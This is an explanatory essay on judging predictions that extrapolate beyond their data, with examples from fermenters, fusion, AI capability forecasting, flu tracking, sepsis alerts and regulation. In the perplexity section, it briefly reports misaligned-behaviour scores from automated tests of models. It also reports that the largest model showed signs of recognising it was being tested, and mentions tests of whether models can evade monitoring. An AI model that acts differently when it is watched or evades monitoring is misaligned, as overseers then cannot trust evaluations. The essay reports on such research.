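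Conformal prediction does not assume that the model's form is right. It sets the width of a prediction interval from the model's errors on cases that were not in the training data. With 19 such errors, a 90% interval extends on each side of the prediction by the 18th smallest absolute error. If the new case is exchangeable with the other 19, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The error is therefore among the 18 smallest, and the true value inside the interval, at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is.

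A shift removes this guarantee. Suppose the errors in ln y have a standard deviation of 0.10 on familiar machines, which gives a 90% interval of about ±0.16. If predictions for a new machine have the same scatter but are 0.20 too high on average, the interval will contain the measured value only about 36% of the time.

Weighting the old errors can restore the guarantee in some cases, as the statistician Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019. Each error's weight is the frequency of its inputs in the new conditions divided by their frequency in the old ones. Suppose 80 of 100 old cases come from small machines and 20 from large ones, but the new cases will be split evenly. Errors on small machines then get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and errors on large machines get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Because the weights are uneven, the 100 errors are equivalent to only 64 equally weighted errors.

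This method works only if the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same and the old data include cases like the new ones. For a machine twice as large as any in the old data, the share of similar old cases is zero, so the weight is infinite and the method returns an infinitely wide interval. That result is correct, because no narrower interval can be guaranteed without further assumptions.

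An analyst can assume that the next machine is exchangeable with earlier ones, then hold out each earlier machine in turn and record its average error. With 18 machines, the width of the 90% interval is set by the largest of the 18 errors. A 95% interval would need at least 19 machines, so any 95% interval reported for a new tokamak must depend on something besides these errors, usually an assumed form for the scaling law.

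Bryant and Liu adapted conformal prediction to language models by imitating extrapolation. They sort the runs by computation or amount of data, fit the law to the lowest 40%, and record its errors on the runs above that point. They then move the cut up by 5% and repeat until it passes 85%. If the middle 90% of the errors in ln L run from −0.02 to 0.06, where a positive error means that the prediction was too high, a predicted loss of 3.00 gets an interval from 3.00 · e^−0.06 to 3.00 · e^0.02, or 2.83 to 3.06. The interval extends further below the prediction than above it because the law tends to overpredict.

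This is a clear improvement on the bootstrap because it includes errors from a wrong functional form, provided they have already begun to appear in the data. It still has no strict guarantee, because the pool mixes short extrapolations with long ones, and the real prediction goes beyond the end of the data, where no errors could be recorded. If errors grow with distance, the interval will be too narrow for a long extrapolation.

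Bayesian methods start from a set of plausible curves and give more weight to those that agree with the measurements. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a transformer on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, some with bends and some that fall, rise and fall again. The transformer receives the first part of a real curve and returns a range of probabilities for the rest. On three of four collections of real curves, its probabilities matched the actual frequencies better than those from the other methods. The match was still poor, since the average squared differences correspond to typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points, although some of this may be noise from curves with few points.

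The choice of artificial curves also matters. Lee and colleagues never trained the network to expect a new bend after a falling stretch, because they considered such bends too hard to predict and thought allowing for them would make the forecasts too uncertain. In one real example, the error began to rise just after the measurements stopped, and the network did not predict the rise. Leaving out such bends may well improve the average forecast, but the interval then excludes a regime change after steady improvement, which is the event a cautious planner would most want to know about.

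The simplest check on prediction intervals is to count how often they contain the outcome. Hu and colleagues trained a network to predict language models' scores, and its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the results. This is close, but it is an average over many tasks and runs, so the intervals for a particular unfamiliar group could be much worse. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends checking a fitted curve against held-out pilot scales and repeated runs before using it to allocate a larger budget.

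### What a distance check can do

The geographers Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed a widely used check in 2021, which they call the area of applicability. It rescales the inputs and weights each one by its importance in the fitted model. For a new case, it divides the distance to the nearest training case by the average distance between training cases. It then makes the same calculation for each training case, looking for the nearest case only in other parts of the cross-validation split. The threshold is the largest of these results that isn't an outlier. The cross-validation error should apply on average to new cases below the threshold, but the method gives no error estimate for cases above it.

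Distance from the training data, weighted by each input's importance, is helpful for maps, where it can mark regions that the data don't cover. But it can't replace an error estimate. The importance weights come from the old data, so an input that never varied there gets no weight. If every tokamak in a database had carbon walls, for example, the same machine with a metal wall would seem no farther from the data. Linnenbrink and colleagues make a similar point about variables missing from a map's inputs. A place can resemble the training data in every recorded variable and still follow a different relation.

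Distance from the training data can also flag an accurate prediction as unreliable, because a correct law stays accurate however far away the new case is. In the fusion tests of Wang and colleagues, distance had little correlation with the error that the network's correction added. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect relationship, averaged 0.14 for high-field machines and 0.01 for large ones.

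A large distance from the training data is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence, but a small distance does not guarantee that a prediction is accurate. With enough held-out groups, plotting their errors against their distances will show whether distance predicts error for the model being tested.

### A test plan for an invented case

A company grows microbes in fermenters, which are stirred tanks with air bubbling through them. The microbes need oxygen, and the oxygen transfer coefficient measures how quickly it passes from the bubbles into the liquid. The company has 12 fermenters, each with twice the volume of the one before, from 20 litres to 41 cubic metres. It wants to build a 164-cubic-metre one. If the coefficient in the new fermenter is much lower than predicted, the microbes will suffocate.

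| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Predict the coefficient at four times the largest existing volume |
| Data | 1,500 runs on 12 fermenters, with 800 of the runs from two of them |
| Held-out groups | Each of the six largest fermenters in turn, training only on those with at most a quarter of its volume |
| Independent tests | Six |
| Baselines | The training average; a power law in stirring power per volume and air speed; a tuned neural network |
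| Other candidates | The power law with volume added; a residual model |
| Settings | Within each training set, predict the largest fermenter from those with at most a quarter of its volume, and keep the settings that do best |
| Error measures | Average error and RMSE in the logarithm of the coefficient, with no R² |
| Repeats | Ten complete runs, reporting the median and the worst |
| Reporting | Every fermenter separately, in order of size |
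| Interval | The largest of the six average errors, which supports at most 86% confidence |
| Distance check | Compare power, air speed and anything that never varied before, such as the stirrer design |
| Forecast | Publish it with a date before the new fermenter's first run |

The interval's 86% comes from the same ranking argument as before, which gives 6/7 here. This assumes that the new fermenter is exchangeable with the six in the test.

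Suppose the power law's average errors, from the smallest of the six fermenters to the largest, are 0.02, −0.05, 0.04, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.15, where a positive error means that the prediction was too high. Their mean is only 0.06, but the errors rise by about 0.035 per doubling in size over the last three fermenters, so the new one, two doublings larger, might have an error of about 0.22. The law would then predict about 25% more oxygen transfer than the fermenter delivers. The planned interval of ±0.15 would not include this error, because a steady trend means that the six errors aren't exchangeable with the next one. The company could correct the forecast for the trend, but it should publish both versions, since it thought of the correction only after seeing the results.

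## Basing a high-stakes decision on an extrapolated prediction

The fermenter company still has to decide how much culture to put in its new tank, although none of its tests reaches 164 cubic metres. It can use the prediction errors from smaller fermenters to estimate how far below the prediction to plan.

### A margin from held-out errors

Suppose the law predicts that the new fermenter can supply enough oxygen for 100 kilograms of microbes, and the company plans for q kilograms. Each kilogram beyond what the fermenter can support costs ten units, because the microbes die. Each kilogram of unused capacity costs one unit. Let p be the probability that the fermenter supports less than q. Adding a kilogram to the plan costs ten units with probability p and saves one unit with probability 1 − p, so the best plan is the one where

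10p = 1 − p

This gives p = 1/11, or about 9%.

The company can use held-out errors to turn this probability into a margin. Suppose it had tested the law on ten held-out fermenters and found no trend in the errors with size. The errors in the logarithm were −0.12, −0.08, −0.05, −0.02, 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.15, with positive errors again meaning predictions that were too high. If the new fermenter is exchangeable with these ten, its error has a 1/11 chance of exceeding the largest of theirs, by the ranking argument behind conformal intervals. The right margin is therefore 0.15, and the company should plan for 100 · e^−0.15, or 86 kilograms. If both mistakes cost the same, p would be 1/2, the margin would be the median error of 0.015, and the plan would be 98.5 kilograms.

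With only the six held-out fermenters of the original test plan, the new error would have a one in seven chance of exceeding the largest of their errors, which is too risky at these costs. If being too optimistic were 100 times as bad as being too cautious, p would be 1/101, and the ranking argument would require 100 independent groups, far more than the fusion database has. Anyone who sets a margin against a disaster therefore has to assume a probability for errors larger than any yet seen, and the margin depends mostly on that assumption.

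### When two laws disagree

Suppose a second law fits the existing fermenters equally well and has the same held-out errors, but predicts 70 kilograms. The short laws for SPARC disagree in this way, and so do the two density rules for ITER.

If the two laws are equally likely to be right, the company should plan for about 63 kilograms. At that level there is almost no risk under the first law, so all of the acceptable 1/11 risk can come from the second. Since the second law has a 50% chance of being right, the plan can be too high in 2/11 of the cases when that law is right. A new error has a 2/11 chance of exceeding the second-largest of ten errors, so the margin is that second-largest error, 0.11, and 70 · e^−0.11 is about 63.

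Averaging the two predictions would be a mistake here. The average is 85 kilograms, and the usual margin reduces it to 73, but a plan based on 73 kilograms would still be too high about a third of the time, because the second law predicts less than that.

The company only has to judge whether the pessimistic law has more than a 1/11 chance of being right. If it does, the plan has to come down into that law's range. That leaves capacity idle if the first law turns out to be right, because the company could then have planned for 86 kilograms. A measurement that showed which law is right would save about 23 kilograms of idle capacity half the time, so it is worth paying for if it costs less than about 12 kilograms of idle capacity.

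### Moving in stages

The company can get such a measurement by extending the range gradually. It builds a system slightly beyond the data, compares the result with a prediction made beforehand, refits the law, and takes the next step only if the error is within a bound set in advance. Without a fixed bound, the company could easily explain away each bad result as a special case.

In the four-point example, the true relation is y = x/(1 + x/50), and the initial measurements stop at x = 8. In the table, x doubles at each stage, and the power law is refitted after each new measurement, either to all the points or to only the last two.

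| Stage | True y | Law fitted to all points | Law fitted to last two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 16 | 12.1 | 13.4 (11% too high) | 12.8 (6%) |
| x = 32 | 19.5 | 23.7 (22%) | 21.3 (9%) |
| x = 64 | 28.1 | 39.1 (39%) | 31.4 (12%) |

With a bound of 15%, someone using all the points would stop at x = 32, after an error of 22%. A single step from 8 to 64 would have produced an error of 75%. The growing errors also show that the form of the law is wrong. Refitting to only the last two points works better here because the measurements are exact, but with noisy data, a slope from two points would be very unreliable.

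Staging takes time and money, and sometimes it isn't possible. An intermediate system may cost nearly as much as the final one, as with a tokamak halfway between JET and ITER. The decision may be all or nothing, or the harm may take longer to appear than the time between stages. Staging also doesn't help if the first stage to go wrong is catastrophic.

A sudden change between two stages is another problem, because prediction errors may be small until it happens. Some abilities of language models appear suddenly. Du (2024) found that performance on certain tasks stays at the level of random guessing until the loss falls below a threshold. A developer who increased a model's size in careful steps could see no improvement on such a task for several steps and then a large one.

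### Forecasting AI capabilities

Governments and developers who plan safeguards for AI have to guess what models will be able to do in a year or two. The best-known trend for this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, and it had been doubling about every seven months.

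At that rate, the horizon would have reached 2^(20/7), or about seven hours, after 20 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the two numbers are comparable, the old trend's prediction was too low by a factor of nearly four.

The 2025 results and the newer ones are only roughly comparable, because the tasks changed. The 2025 study used two sets of research and software tasks and 66 shorter ones. The new tests include tasks that are more open-ended or take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An earlier revision had also added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and *METR Time Horizons* notes that the estimated pace of progress became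 much faster. Estimates for single models are also very uncertain near the top of the range. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the faster rate.

The change of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress became 90% faster from April 2024 on Epoch AI's own index, which combines many benchmarks, and 40% faster from October 2024 on METR's measure. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train heavily by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers. The 2025 study had warned that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, so forecasters already had two laws to choose from. However,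 Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that the evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

A second regime change may be under way, because AI now does part of the work of improving AI. METR examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

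It is also unclear how far a benchmark horizon applies to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the 50% horizon at a few hours at most, far below 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that extrapolating METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. METR's own tests of judgment give some support to this view, since models designed evaluations for its staff, who found none of them useful.

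Naam seems right about the level, but the same data show rapid growth. In March, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months. Naam's claim of slower growth concerns the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, which are the relevant ones for a planner who needs reliable agents.

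Someone preparing safeguards can treat the two rates like the company's two laws, except that a forecast that is too low is now the worse mistake. Over the next year, the older rate would take a 27-hour horizon to about 90 hours and the newer one to about 270. If being unprepared is ten times as bad as preparing too early, the planner should prepare for the longer horizon if the newer rate has at least about a 1/11 chance of continuing. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning grew to a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, matches the tenfold yearly growth described in that paper, so it shows no slowdown yet.

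### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they want to base the limits on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it contains the same information as the loss. A loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of 2.1, about as much uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

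*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the case for perplexity. On OpenAI's own code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but says that nobody knows what they will be. The loss is therefore easier to extrapolate than the abilities that make a limit necessary. The unreliable scaling laws for task scores present the same difficulty.

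Jared Kaplan, who worked on OpenAI's 2020 scaling law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan considers the loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after the training that determines the loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the key comparison, which uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

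| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the two models that were not trained to reason at length, would predict an index of about 128 for o3. o3's actual index was 149. A limit of 0.89 on the loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Reinforcement learning changed the level of ability that corresponds to a given loss, a change known as concept shift in other models.

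The relation may have changed again in 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), METR calculated that OpenAI's loss has been falling 4 to 10 times faster since the start of the year, without a similar acceleration in the capability index. This is harder to interpret than the table because equal steps on the index may not represent equal gains. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can rank models but don't show how much better one is than another. If so, we can learn little by comparing how fast the index and the loss change.

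Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make the loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A limit on the first stage of training might also push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behaviour scored 3.19 for the smallest of four recent models and 2.67 for the largest, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested.

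The two companies' positions are closer than this suggests. Pachocki's essay already lists the omission of later training as a weakness and calls for other measurements, while Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Still, Kaplan's main point seems correct. As thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit on loss alone would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. A capability index, however, can measure only abilities that somebody has already written a test for.

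### Two predictions that failed in use

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures a week or two late, while Google could count searches immediately. Google's engineers screened 50 million common search terms, chose 45 whose combined frequency tracked the official figures, and fitted a straight line to the transformed data. On held-out weeks from the 2007–08 season, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

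Google Flu Trends used a short formula whose inputs were selected from an enormous number of candidate search terms. In 2009 it underestimated the first wave of the swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season, and Google revised it. In the winter of 2012–13 it predicted about twice the official peak. The political scientist David Lazer and colleagues found in 2014 that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Its average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from the CDC's delayed figures. Changes to Google's search service and heavy news coverage of flu probably led people without flu to search for it more, so the earlier relation between searches and illness no longer held.

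The searches were still useful. Combining them with the CDC's delayed figures reduced the error to 0.23 points in the same study. Google began using CDC data in 2014 and stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. Researchers later got better results by combining both sources in models that they refit every week, a form of staged extension in time.

The second case is a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies medical records software to many American hospitals, built the model and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63.

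At the alert threshold tested, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Only about one in eight alarms (12%) was correct. Different patients may explain part of the drop in AUC, but Epic's tests and the new one also differed in the definition of sepsis and the timing of the predictions.

In 2024, another Michigan team found that Epic's sepsis model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time when the team counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before staff ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected an infection. In 2022, Epic had changed the model's inputs and its definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their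 own patients before using it.

A local trial on past records, with alerts switched off, could have revealed the poor performance before anyone relied on the model. Such a trial would not have been enough for Google Flu Trends, because its inputs changed after launch. Its users needed to compare its estimates continuously with the official figures and to have a rule for when to stop using it.

### What regulators ask for

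Nuclear regulators have dealt with extrapolation for decades, because nobody can test a severe accident on a full-size power reactor. Engineers simulate accidents with computer codes and check the codes against experiments at smaller test facilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.203, from 2005, sets out 20 steps for showing that such a code is adequate. Applicants may use another method if they can justify it.

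Several of the steps are about scale. Applicants first rank the physical processes that matter in the accident, such as how fast steam condenses. They then use dimensionless variables to identify which features of the reactor a test facility reproduces and which it distorts. For example, a narrow pipe in a small facility loses more heat through its walls, relative to its volume, than a wider pipe in the reactor. In later steps, applicants assess whether each part of the code, and then the whole code, still works at the reactor's size, and how large the remaining biases and uncertainties are. An applicant whose code closely matches a small facility must therefore also explain why the match should carry over to the reactor.

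Engineers often add a margin by running a simulation code 59 times with uncertain inputs drawn at random. Each result has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile of possible results, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The highest of the 59 is therefore at or above that percentile with 95% confidence. This margin accounts for uncertainty in the inputs but not for errors in the code's physics, which would affect every run.

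In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance that ties the amount of evidence needed for an AI model to the risk of using it to support decisions about drugs. The developer states the question and exactly how the model will help answer it, then judges the risk from how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. For example, a model might select which patients can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. If the model alone decides, both the dependence on the model and the seriousness of an error are high, and the developer needs much stronger evidence than if a doctor also checks each patient.

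In December 2024, the FDA issued guidance on planned changes to AI models in medical devices. A manufacturer can describe how it will update a model, how it will test each update, and what results the update must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This resembles extending a prediction in stages, within a limit set beforehand, although the plan regulates changes to the model and can't prevent changes in the patients.

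Laws on advanced AI mostly use a simpler trigger. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as 机器之心 notes. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some of the most capable, with less computation than that. Better algorithms had weakened the relation between computation and ability that the threshold relied on. Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, which would cover more models now but would still rely on a relation that keeps changing.
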